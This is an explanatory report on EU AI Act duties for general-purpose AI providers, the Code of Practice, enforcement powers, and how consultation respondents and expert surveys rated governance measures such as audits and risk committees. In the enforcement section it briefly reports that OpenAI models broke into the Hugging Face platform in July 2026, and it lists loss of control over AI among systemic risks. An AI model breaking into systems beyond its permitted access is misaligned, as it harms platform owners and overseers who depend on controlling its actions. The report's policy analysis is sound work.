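# Governance measures for general-purpose AI providers under the EU AI Act, and how stakeholders rank them

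## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and what a governance measure is

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's main law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of these rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot. A separate part, Chapter V, concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many products. The duties in Chapter V fall on the provider, the company or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

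Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risk. The legal definition, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks specific to these models' high-impact capabilities. Such a risk must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or through negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes among its examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

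The Act leaves open how a provider should organise itself to do this. Article 55, which contains the duty, does not specify whether the board needs a risk committee, who inside the company may stop a release, or whether an outside auditor should check the test results. The Act's non-binding preamble gives accountability and governance processes as an example of what a provider might put in place, but does not describe any. A provider therefore has to choose among many possible committees, records and outside checks, and a voluntary code of practice only partly narrows that choice.

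### Two tiers of duty

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. As the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out, the provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
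- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also track serious incidents, meaning events involving the model that lead to harm of a kind listed in the Act, and report them to the authorities. Finally, they must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

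The boundary between the tiers depends mainly on the computing power used in training. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training used more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the higher threshold.

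Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, so the Act doesn't rely on it alone. The Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk on other criteria, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* says that a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue, through a set procedure, that the model's particular characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. The Commission can also revise the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

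### The Code of Practice

Article 56 instructs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, these should cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The law set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the codes. Under *Article 56*, if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself.

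The AI Office first asked stakeholders how far they agreed with twenty possible governance measures, in a questionnaire that closed on 18 September 2024. Independent experts then chaired four working groups: transparency and copyright (Working Group 1), risk assessment (Working Group 2), technical mitigation (Working Group 3), and providers' internal risk management and governance (Working Group 4). The first draft of the code came out in November 2024, and LexisNexis' *EU General-Purpose AI Draft Code* (2024) reported that close to 1,000 stakeholders would scrutinise it. The third draft followed in March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply.

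The final Code has no separate governance chapter. In the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 all appear under a single Safety and Security chapter, which corresponds to Article 55. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the ten commitments of the Safety and Security chapter. In short, a signatory commits to:

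1. adopt, implement and update a Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk;
2. identify the systemic risks stemming from its model;
3. analyse each of those risks, including through model evaluations;
4. set criteria for acceptable risk and decide on that basis whether to proceed;
5. implement safety mitigations throughout the model's life;
6. protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access;
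7. send the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards before placing it on the market;
8. assign responsibility and resources for managing systemic risk, and promote a healthy risk culture;
9. track, document and report serious incidents;
10. document how it implements the chapter, and publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports as necessary.

More detailed measures stand behind each commitment. Small and medium-sized providers may give less detail in their Model Reports where their capacity requires it.

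Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider can sign one chapter without the others. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. The Commission and the European AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, judged it adequate in August 2025, so a signatory does not have to defend its general approach from scratch. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

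The Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so authorities can still find a signatory in breach. The Act offers stronger protection through a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume at the outset that the provider complies. Providers gain that presumption only by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

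LexisNexis wrote in 2024 that following a code of practice would also bring a presumption of conformity. Legislators rejected that reading in July 2026 in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect and not granting a presumption of conformity. A signatory that has an exemplary Framework on file but ignores it in practice would still be in breach.

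The same law removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. *Article 56 Codes of practice* preserves the old wording. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations and publishes its assessment. Article 53 still refers to an "approved code of practice", apparently a leftover, but recital 41 makes clear that providers can rely on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate.

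### Enforcement as of December 2026

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 88 makes the Commission solely responsible for supervising general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act but cannot enforce Chapter V themselves.

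Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) lists the AI Office's main powers by article. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), access a model to evaluate it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also require a provider to take a model off the market. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

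A further regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure in more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it includes rules on the technical means by which providers must give access to a model, the selection of independent experts, and a provider's right to respond to preliminary findings before a fine. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent those requests two weeks after the regulation took effect.

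Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Since leading providers replace their best models every few months, this grace period mostly covers models that are no longer at the frontier.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not amend the two tiers of duty, the powers in Articles 91 to 93, the fines in Article 101 or the 2027 date for older models. It also gave the AI Office the power to carry out on-site inspections and impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These new powers cover certain AI systems, including those a provider builds on its own model, but do not extend to Chapter V, which governs general-purpose models.

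It is less certain that the AI Office has enough staff to use its powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus added a requirement that the AI Office receive adequate resources, but this is subject to the ordinary budget procedure, so the law guarantees no particular sum.

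The AI Office has already faced some political pressure to be more active. Gao reports that after OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models. A supervisor of this size will probably depend heavily on the records providers keep and on what insiders and outside experts tell it, so the Office has its own stake in which governance measures providers adopt.

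### What counts as a governance measure

A governance measure is a rule, role, record or outside check that shapes how a provider makes decisions about risk. It differs from risk assessment, which examines how dangerous a model is, and from technical mitigation, which changes the model, or the software and hardware around it, to make harm less likely.

Suppose a test shows that a model gives useful help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The test is risk assessment, and retraining the model to refuse such requests is technical mitigation. Governance covers what happens between the two, such as a rule that the result must reach a named executive before launch, that executive's authority to postpone the launch, and a written record of the reasons for the decision. These measures affect whether the company acts on what it knows and whether anyone can later find out why it did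 or did not, but they don't make the model safer by themselves.

The Code's ten commitments include risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance. Commitments 2 and 3 are risk assessment, and Commitments 5 and 6 are mostly technical mitigation. The commitments on the Framework, the Model Report, the allocation of responsibility, incident reporting and documentation are governance. Commitment 4 is both risk assessment and governance, because comparing a risk with a criterion completes the assessment, while setting the criterion and deciding whether to go ahead are governance.

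Governance measures are internal or external. An internal measure works through the provider's own people, such as a risk committee or an internal audit team. Independent directors also count as internal because they act as part of the company, even if they are independent of its management. An external measure depends on someone outside the provider, such as an auditor, a regulator, an academic researcher or a member of the public who reports a fault. The provider may pay the outsider, as companies commonly pay their auditors, but it must not be able to change the outsider's judgement.

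When a provider hires a specialist firm to test whether its model can carry out cyberattacks, the testing is risk assessment, whoever does it. The arrangement around the testing, including the choice of firm, the access it receives and its right to report what it finds, is an external governance measure. If the provider chooses the questions, owns the results and can suppress them, the firm is in effect extra staff and provides no real external check. An evaluation by the AI Office under Article 92 is not an external governance measure, because it is an exercise of public power and not something a provider adopts.

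Encrypting a model's weights is a cybersecurity control that doesn't change the model, but it is still technical mitigation because it directly reduces the chance of theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to run a copy. Under Commitment 6 of the Code, a model is exempt from the security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because stealing it would add little danger.

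Governance covers decisions about the controls, such as who may approve access to the weights, who reviews the access log and who is told about a failed security test. If a company requires two employees to approve every copy of the weights, that decision and the choice of who may approve are governance, while the software lock that blocks a copy with only one approval is technical mitigation.

A usage policy enforced by a filter combines the two in a similar way. The legislators listed usage restrictions and content filters together as possible safeguards in Recital 12 of the Omnibus, which concerns AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. But a policy and a filter can each exist without the other. A filter that blocks requests for malware is technical mitigation, because it would still block them if the provider deleted its policy. If the filter failed, the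 policy would still give the provider grounds to suspend a customer.

A usage policy on its own mainly binds users. It becomes a governance measure to the extent that it also binds the provider, for instance by requiring staff to review repeated violations or a named person to approve exceptions. In surveys and company reports, "a usage policy" may mean contract terms, a filter or a review process, and only the review process clearly shapes the provider's own decisions.

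## The twenty measures put to stakeholders in 2024 and how they answered

The AI Office opened its consultation on general-purpose AI on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, with an initial deadline of 10 September. Euronews (2024) reported that ten trade associations complained in a joint letter that six weeks over the summer recess limited their ability to make "meaningful contributions". They asked for at least two more weeks, and the AI Office extended the deadline by eight days.

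The complete form is public because some respondents posted their copies, such as COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024). The form had 28 questions in three sections: transparency and copyright, systemic risk, and the later review of the Code. Respondents could answer as many questions as they liked. Most comment boxes held 700 characters, roughly a hundred words, but anyone could upload a longer document.

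Questions 22 to 25 dealt with internal risk management and governance, the subject of Working Group 4. Only question 23 produced answers that could be counted. In the others, the AI Office asked how governance measures should reflect differences in size between providers (question 22), requested links to good practice (question 24), and asked what challenges providers could face in implementing the measures (question 25).

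### The question and the list

In question 23, the AI Office listed twenty measures and asked respondents how far they agreed that providers should take each one to help mitigate systemic risks across a model's entire lifecycle, given "the current state of the art". Because the measures were to come "in addition to serious incident reporting", which was already a legal duty, the list did not include such reporting, and the answers don't show how much respondents supported it.

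Respondents ticked one box per measure: strongly agree, somewhat agree, neither agree nor disagree, disagree, or I don't know. They could also propose other measures and comment on what would make a measure effective in practice.

The AI Office presented the twenty measures as one unsorted list. The table below sorts them into internal, external and mixed measures. A mixed measure needs people both inside and outside the company, usually because outsiders supply information that insiders must act on, or use information that insiders must produce.

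| Group | Measure | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Risk management framework | A set process for handling risk across the model's lifecycle |
| Internal | Independent oversight functions | Bodies inside the company that check decisions on matters such as risk and ethics |
| Internal | Traceability | Records of the datasets, processes and decisions behind a model |
| Internal | Staff familiarity with duties | Staff who know their own duties and the company's risk practices |
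| Internal | Responsible scaling policies | Commitments to add safeguards, or to pause, as models become more capable |
| Internal | Acceptable use policies | Rules on what users may do with the model |
| Internal | Resource allocation | Internal resources for assessing, mitigating and researching systemic risk |
| Internal | Security controls | Physical, cyber and information security |
| Internal | Human oversight mechanisms | No further detail on the form |
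| Internal | Know-your-customer practices | Checks on who is getting access to the model |
| Internal | Near-miss logging | Recording, reporting and following up near misses |
| Internal | Remediation | Fixing problems and vulnerabilities that appear in deployment |
| Internal | Updating and availability limits | Mandatory model updates and a cap on a model's availability |
| Mixed | Whistleblower protections | Safeguards for staff who report wrongdoing, inside the company or to authorities |
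| Mixed | Responsible release practices | Staged release, particularly before a provider open-sources a model with systemic risk |
| Mixed | Transparency reports | Model cards, system cards or data sheets, which describe a model, a product or a dataset |
| Mixed | Complaints handling and redress | Channels for complaints, with bug bounties as the example |
| External | External accountability | Third-party audits, or access for researchers to the model or to aggregated data |
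| External | Stakeholder involvement | Work with a diverse set of groups, including affected communities |
| External | Third-party and user discovery | Ways for outsiders to find and report problems and vulnerabilities |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, a provider can log near misses only for its own engineers or share the log with a regulator. Security controls and remediation are mostly technical mitigation, so the list is somewhat broader than governance in the strict sense.

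Only three of the twenty measures are external, partly because the AI Office had already listed third-party involvement in risk assessment under question 13 and independent external evaluators under question 15.

### Who answered

According to CEPIC (2024), a European association of picture agencies, the consultation had 427 respondents. Industry made up 32% of them, rightsholders 25%, civil society 16% and academia 13%. The remaining respondents, about 60, were in other categories such as public authorities. At least half represented start-ups and other small organisations, and around 250 of the organisations were based in the EU.

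The total is consistent with the "almost 430 submissions" reported in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). CEPIC also mentions "over 1,000 written submissions", which matches neither number. It may have confused the submissions with the nearly 1,000 people who attended the plenary.

Most industry respondents were not providers of general-purpose models. The form had separate categories for providers, downstream companies that build AI systems on providers' models, and other industry organisations. Robert Gorwa of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center and the technology law scholar Michael Veale later requested the responses from the Commission under the EU's access-to-documents rules, and their letters contain rough counts. In *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, Gorwa referred to 22 documents from providers. In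 *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, Veale put the contributions from other industry organisations at about 60 and those from public authorities at 11.

Providers would have to carry out the twenty measures, but they made up only about 5% of the sample that rated them, if each of the 22 documents is one response. The number of provider companies may be lower than 22, because the category also covered organisations acting on providers' behalf.

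Many respondents were mainly interested in the questions on copyright. Rightsholders alone outnumbered providers by almost five to one. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, concentrated on transparency and copyright in its response, according to its *The Alliance Files Comments on AI Code of Practice*. The Society of Audiovisual Authors (SAA) left its comment boxes on governance empty. So did COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain and often opposes rightsholders, although it wrote at length about how publishers should be able to opt out of AI training. These organisations may still have ticked ratings in the table next to the comment boxes, but if so, they were rating measures outside their main field.

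### Five measures with broad agreement

The AI Office presented initial results at the plenary on 30 September 2024, twelve days after the consultation closed. CEPIC's executive director, Sylvie Fodor, attended, and the association published an account three days later. According to CEPIC, all groups broadly agreed on the need for five governance measures:

- traceability of datasets, processes and decisions during development;
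- a risk management framework across the model's lifecycle;
- transparency reports, such as model or system cards;
- mechanisms for human oversight;
- internal resources for assessing and mitigating risk.

This attendee's summary of a presentation gives no percentages for the governance measures, though CEPIC reports that about 90% of respondents supported two technical measures, data governance and trustworthy model design. Support for the governance measures may have been as high, or "broad agreement" may mean closer to two thirds.

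It is also unclear whether traceability came first. CEPIC's list of technical measures follows the order of the questionnaire, so it is evidently not a ranking. Its governance list does not follow that order, because the questionnaire puts the risk management framework before traceability and internal resources before transparency reports. The AI Office may have sorted the governance measures by support, or Fodor may have noted them in this order.

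Four of the five measures are internal and one, transparency reports, is mixed. This is weak evidence that stakeholders preferred to leave governance to the companies themselves, because the list had so few external measures that five picked at random would include none of them about 40% of the time. CEPIC's account leaves out the other fifteen measures, which may also have had plenty of support.

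All five measures required little of the leading providers beyond what the law or existing practice already involved, and none required them to let outsiders examine their work. Article 53 requires technical documentation that covers training and testing, which is much of what traceability means. The AI Office's form described model cards and data sheets as "widely adopted".

The AI Office promised on the form to publish a summary based on aggregated data, and the Commission said at the plenary that the results would follow in the autumn. The Commission does not appear to have published them. It published a full report on another consultation on the Act, about prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system. According to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, that report covers all 88 questions, and industry submitted 47.2% of the nearly 400 replies.

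Full percentages for providers, civil society or any other group are still not available, despite two requests for documents. Gorwa narrowed his request to the 22 provider documents, and the Commission sent him 5 attachments and later another 14. Veale asked for 15 documents and received 16 attachments, but complained that the Commission had left out the longer papers respondents had uploaded with their forms. He appealed in September 2025 and was still waiting for part of the reply that December. Neither exchange of letters contains a breakdown of the ratings by group. Even if every attachment were a separate response, the 35 files would cover only about 8% of the submissions.

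### Where providers parted from the others

CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, gives the clearest report of a split between providers and other stakeholders in *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements*, a short digest of the same plenary. The other stakeholders wanted providers to disclose data sources such as licensed and scraped content, while providers were more reluctant to give details of open datasets. The two sides also differed on the stricter measures against risk, such as third-party audits.

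CADE doesn't say how large the gap on audits was or which question it came from. Questions 13, 15 and 23 all covered outside scrutiny, with different wording and examples. The direction of the disagreement is easier to infer because industry groups publicly objected to mandatory audits soon afterwards.

*European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024), published by the technology trade association CCIA, reports a legal argument by Yann Padova, who had co-written a study of how to draft the Code. Padova objected that the AI Office had raised third-party audits in its consultations although the Act never requires them. He also counted internal risk management among the subjects outside the Act's scope. He is right that the Act's text does not require third-party audits, but his point about internal risk management is much weaker, because Article 55 requires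 providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk and the preamble names governance processes as one way to do so.

A month later, the software industry association BSA commented on the first draft of the Code in *EU* (2024), asking for risk assessments and audits to be voluntary and proportionate. Its position on audits is compatible with the Act, but voluntary risk assessments are not, at least for models with systemic risk, unless BSA meant only external assessments.

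### The reasons each side gave

Industry groups mostly argued that the Code should stay close to what leading providers already did. SIIA, a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, recommended in *Multi-stakeholder Consultation on Trustworthy General Purpose AI* (2024) that the first Code be based on existing best practice. Later versions could add to it if experience showed a need. SIIA argued that detailed rules could soon be out of date because the science of measuring advanced models was at an early stage. It also warned against compliance burdens that outweigh the benefits of making models available.

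On governance itself, the American Chamber of Commerce Ireland asked only that the Code reflect existing frameworks (*Public Consultation*, 2024). It named ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. Companies that operate in several countries would then not need a separate system for Europe. SIIA made the same case for international alignment.

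The Center for Data Innovation's *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation ‘Future-Proof AI Act’* goes further in limiting what providers should have to do. The think tank wanted obligations to focus on observed risks rather than speculative ones. It entered "N/A" for the governance working group, so any count of opinions on the twenty measures would not include its preference for a light Code.

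SIIA also argued that providers have a commercial interest in good practice, because it builds trust and helps them sell their models. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as unreliable answers, but less convincing for systemic risks, where much of the harm can fall on people who never bought the product. A company whose model helped someone build a biological weapon would suffer only after the event, and much less than the victims. The advice to leave speculative risks aside has a similar problem, since some of the risks the Act covers would be catastrophic the first time anyone observed them.

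Civil-society and professional groups were more worried that governance would exist only on paper. Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital rights organisation, asked providers to publish their risk assessments in its comment on question 23. Without publication, it wrote, an internal assessment can easily become "a performative check box exercise". It wanted the public to see, at a minimum, detailed information about the model, the assessment method, the main risks, the measures against them and the stakeholders the provider had consulted.

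The Actuarial Association of Europe, which represents a profession that manages risk for insurers and pension funds, warned that providers could concentrate on performance indicators and neglect every other risk. It noted that business goals can influence whether a company identifies and resolves an ethical problem. It wanted the governance section to come first in the Code and to focus on responsibility rather than reporting, and it asked for the Code to be no more than ten pages long.

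The industry groups' main objection to publication was that it could expose trade secrets or help attackers. SIIA still recommended model cards as the "bedrock" of transparency, provided they stayed flexible. CEPIC reports broad agreement on "transparency reports", but SIIA and Homo Digitalis could both have strongly agreed with that measure while disagreeing about whether the public should see a provider's risk assessment.

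Stakeholders agreed more on question 22, which concerned the size of the provider. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2024), an industry-side policy group, wrote that all organisations must have effective governance, whatever their size, and suggested helping smaller ones with templates, shared tools and workshops. The Actuarial Association of Europe, in its *AI Office Consultation on Trustworthy general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2024), likewise asked for measures in proportion to potential harm and market reach, regardless of size. It suggested that a start-up that cannot afford extensive governance could restrict what people may use its model for. That would work for a specialised product, but it would be difficult for a provider whose model sells because it can do almost anything, and impossible to enforce reliably once a provider has released the weights.

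Answers to question 25, on the greatest challenges, also overlapped. CIPL cited a shortage of technical experts and the difficulty of keeping employees engaged with the technology. The Actuarial Association of Europe doubted that everyone with access to a model would understand it well enough to recognise a risk. Both answers support the modest measure of making sure staff know their duties, which is not among CEPIC's five.

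The groups disagreed most about involving outsiders in assessments, though even CIPL accepted a potential role for voluntary third-party risk assessments. It thought that whether to require any third-party mechanism should depend on the context and the model's potential for risk, and it listed an ethics council to oversee model evaluations among the practices that providers could adopt where feasible. In its comment on question 13, Homo Digitalis strongly advocated independent third-party assessors to support decisions about which risks are unacceptable. In separate comments on the Code, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) called for periodic independent assessments and for accredited third parties free of conflicts of interest.

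The actuaries stood somewhere in between. Their published summary mentions independent oversight and regular audits in general terms, but their comment on question 23 is narrower. There they say providers might need third-party audits when they serve banks and insurers, because of the rules in financial services.

### How much weight the answers can bear

The 427 respondents chose to take part, so their answers do not represent European stakeholders in general. This weakens any claim about the share of stakeholders who support a measure more than it weakens the respondents' arguments, which can be judged on their merits. The summer deadline may also have favoured organisations with staff to spare, although at least half of the respondents were small organisations.

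A total across all respondents can also hide strong opposition from the companies that a measure would affect. If 20 of the 22 providers rejected a measure and all 405 other respondents agreed with it, total agreement would be 95.3% (407 of 427), while agreement among providers would be 9% (2 of 22). Those 20 rejections would lower total agreement by less than five points, whereas it would rise by 25 points if all 107 rightsholders ticked "somewhat agree" instead of "neither".

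These figures assume that every respondent filled in the table, which was optional. If only 250 had done so, the same 20 objections would lower agreement by eight points. CIPL deliberately left every agreement table blank, explaining that it did not know how to interpret options such as "somewhat agree" and that a single tick could not reflect differences between models and contexts. If the AI Office calculated percentages only from completed tables, CIPL's reservations about third-party mechanisms did not lower any of them.

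Providers' answers should not necessarily have counted for more. Providers know best what a measure would cost and whether it is feasible, but they also have an interest in avoiding the cost. A breakdown of answers by group would have let readers allow for both that knowledge and that interest. The drafters, at least, had another way to learn what providers thought, because the European Commission announced workshops for providers alone, in which the chairs could base their questions on the providers' submissions. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) confirms that the first draft drew on contributions to the consultation, but nothing obliged the chairs to follow a majority of respondents.

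The answer scale probably made support look stronger than it was, because it had two grades of agreement and only one of disagreement. Suppose 100 respondents were evenly divided, with 20 each strongly in favour, mildly in favour, neutral, mildly against and strongly against. All 40 supporters would have an answer that fits, but the 20 mild opponents would have to choose between "disagree", which may seem too strong, and "neither". If half of them chose "neither", the result would be 40 in agreement and 30 in disagreement. It is also unclear whether the AI Office counted both grades of agreement when it spoke of broad agreement.

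Several items combined measures that a respondent could reasonably have judged separately. One combined complaints handling with bug bounties, although a company can answer complaints without paying anyone to look for faults. The item on external accountability covered both third-party audits and researchers' access to models or to aggregated data. A provider willing to share aggregated data but opposed to audits could not answer accurately, and neither could a researcher who wanted access but thought audits a waste of money. Another item combined mandatory updates with a limit on a model's availability, so someone who disagreed may have objected to either measure.

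The item on human oversight was only three words long and could be read in at least two ways. CEPIC took it to mean oversight of an AI system's decisions. In a list of governance measures, it could equally mean that a person, rather than an automated test, approves a model's release. The item was among the five most agreed measures, but this is hard to interpret without knowing which meaning respondents had in mind.

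Respondents could also interpret the word "should" differently. Someone could believe that every responsible provider should have a whistleblower policy and still not want the Code to require one. SIIA agreed that providers need to implement best practices in governance, but warned in the same sentence against turning them into burdensome requirements. Answering "strongly agree" therefore did not necessarily mean supporting a new commitment in the Code.

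Finally, the AI Office let respondents strongly agree with all twenty measures in question 23, so they did not have to put one ahead of another. It did ask for a ranking in question 28, where respondents ordered the possible reasons for revising the Code from 1 to 4. Even a complete set of percentages from question 23 would therefore have been a poor guide for a provider with a fixed budget choosing whether to hire an internal auditor or an engineer who investigates near misses.

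## How expert surveys rank the measures

Researchers put lists of measures similar to the AI Office's to specialists in 2023 and again in the summer of 2024. Their results are easy to misread, because a ranking of governance measures can reflect at least three different things:

- agreement that providers should take a measure;
- belief that the measure reduces a given risk;
- priority when respondents can choose only a few measures.

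An expert might agree that every provider should protect whistleblowers, because it is wrong to punish people for honest warnings, but doubt that this would do much to prevent a biological attack, since employees rarely know what a customer intends. Experts' priorities can also depend on how measures overlap. Someone who thinks that an audit of the model and an outside review of the company's own tests would both work well may still choose only one, because the other adds less once the first is in place.

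### Agreement in principle: the 2023 survey

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) measured how much experts agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. Answering 20 of them was optional. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The labs included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, largely the kind of company that Article 55 now covers.

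The scale ran from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and "I don't know" answers did not count towards the mean. The mean across all statements was 1.39. A majority agreed with every statement except the one that labs should notify each other before deploying powerful models. The table gives the results for measures relevant to governance.

| Statement | Mean | Strongly agree | Respondents |
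|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.90 | 92% | 51 |
| Third-party audits of models | 1.80 | 84% | 51 |
| Red teaming (adversarial testing) by outside teams | 1.76 | 82% | 51 |
| Reporting of accidents and near misses | 1.72 | 76% | 51 |
| Bug bounties | 1.50 | 55% | 51 |
| Board risk committee | 1.39 | 54% | 37 |
| Chief risk officer | 1.38 | 50% | 38 |
| Third-party audits of governance | 1.34 | 46% | 37 |
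| Staged deployment | 1.33 | 49% | 51 |
| Internal audit team | 1.29 | 51% | 51 |
| Enterprise risk management framework | 1.00 | 27% | 51 |

Because few people disagreed, most means fall between 1 and 2. If everyone agrees at least somewhat, each answer counts as either 1 or 2, and the mean is 1 plus the share who strongly agree. A mean of 1.8 would then correspond to 80% strongly agreeing, and a mean of 1.3 to 30%. The gap between model audits and internal audit is therefore mostly a difference between strong and mild support.

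On governance audits, 17 respondents strongly agreed, 15 somewhat agreed, two were neutral, one strongly disagreed and two didn't know. The mean was 1.34, which would imply that 34% strongly agreed if everyone with an opinion had either somewhat or strongly agreed. The actual share was 46%, or 49% excluding those who didn't know, because the three neutral or opposed respondents lowered the mean. If those three had somewhat agreed instead, the mean would have been 1.49.

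In the lower half of the table, the order depends on which statistic is used. Internal audit has a lower mean than governance audits but a larger share of strong agreement. With samples of 37 and 51 people, a difference of 0.05 between two means could easily be due to chance. The half-point gap between model audits and internal audit is more than three times its standard error, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

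About half the respondents (25) worked at AGI labs. On average across all the statements, they agreed slightly more (1.54) than respondents from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). The three groups supported third-party model audits almost equally, at 1.80 for lab staff and 1.82 for each of the other two. Lab staff showed less support than academics for internal audit (1.12 against 1.73) and for notifying a state actor before deployment (0.55 against 1.45), but Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any single statement.

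Lab staff supported audits in the 2023 survey, whereas in the consultation providers disagreed with other stakeholders about them. But the survey respondents gave their own opinions, not those of their employers. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, eleven worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, so the results may reflect the views of researchers at one company more than those of the industry.

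### Objections to the 2023 survey

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of this survey in May 2025. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the paper highly, and they disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety* summarises the criticisms, which concern the choice of respondents and statements, and the meaning of agreement.

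The first evaluator suspected that the sample contained too many people who already shared the field's safety priorities, and wrote that the statements captured "agreement in principle" without making respondents weigh the trade-offs of real governance. The second objected that the survey was partly circular, because the researchers took some statements from what labs already did and lab staff then agreed with them. This objection is weaker for model audits, which Schuett and colleagues took from labs' plans rather than their existing practice.

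The *Unjournal evaluation* raises a further objection to the paper's conclusion that labs need to improve their risk governance. The survey asked what labs should do, but showing that they fall short also requires evidence of what they do. Schuett and colleagues relied on public information about the companies for that evidence, so the objection is right that the ratings alone cannot support the conclusion.

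They do not appear to have replied publicly, but they had already conceded several of these points in their paper. They acknowledged a probable bias towards experts they knew and suggested that abstract wording had raised agreement. They called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug" because later work could fill in the details of practices with broad support. This is a reasonable defence of a survey meant to find common ground, but a weaker defence of using it to rank the measures, since a respondent who likes the idea of a board risk committee may dislike every specific version of it.

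### Effect on risk: the 2024 survey

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed experts on both the risk reduction and the priority of measures in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They approached 303 experts, mostly in August 2024. Of these, 76 completed the questionnaire and another 29 started but did not finish it. The respondents specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

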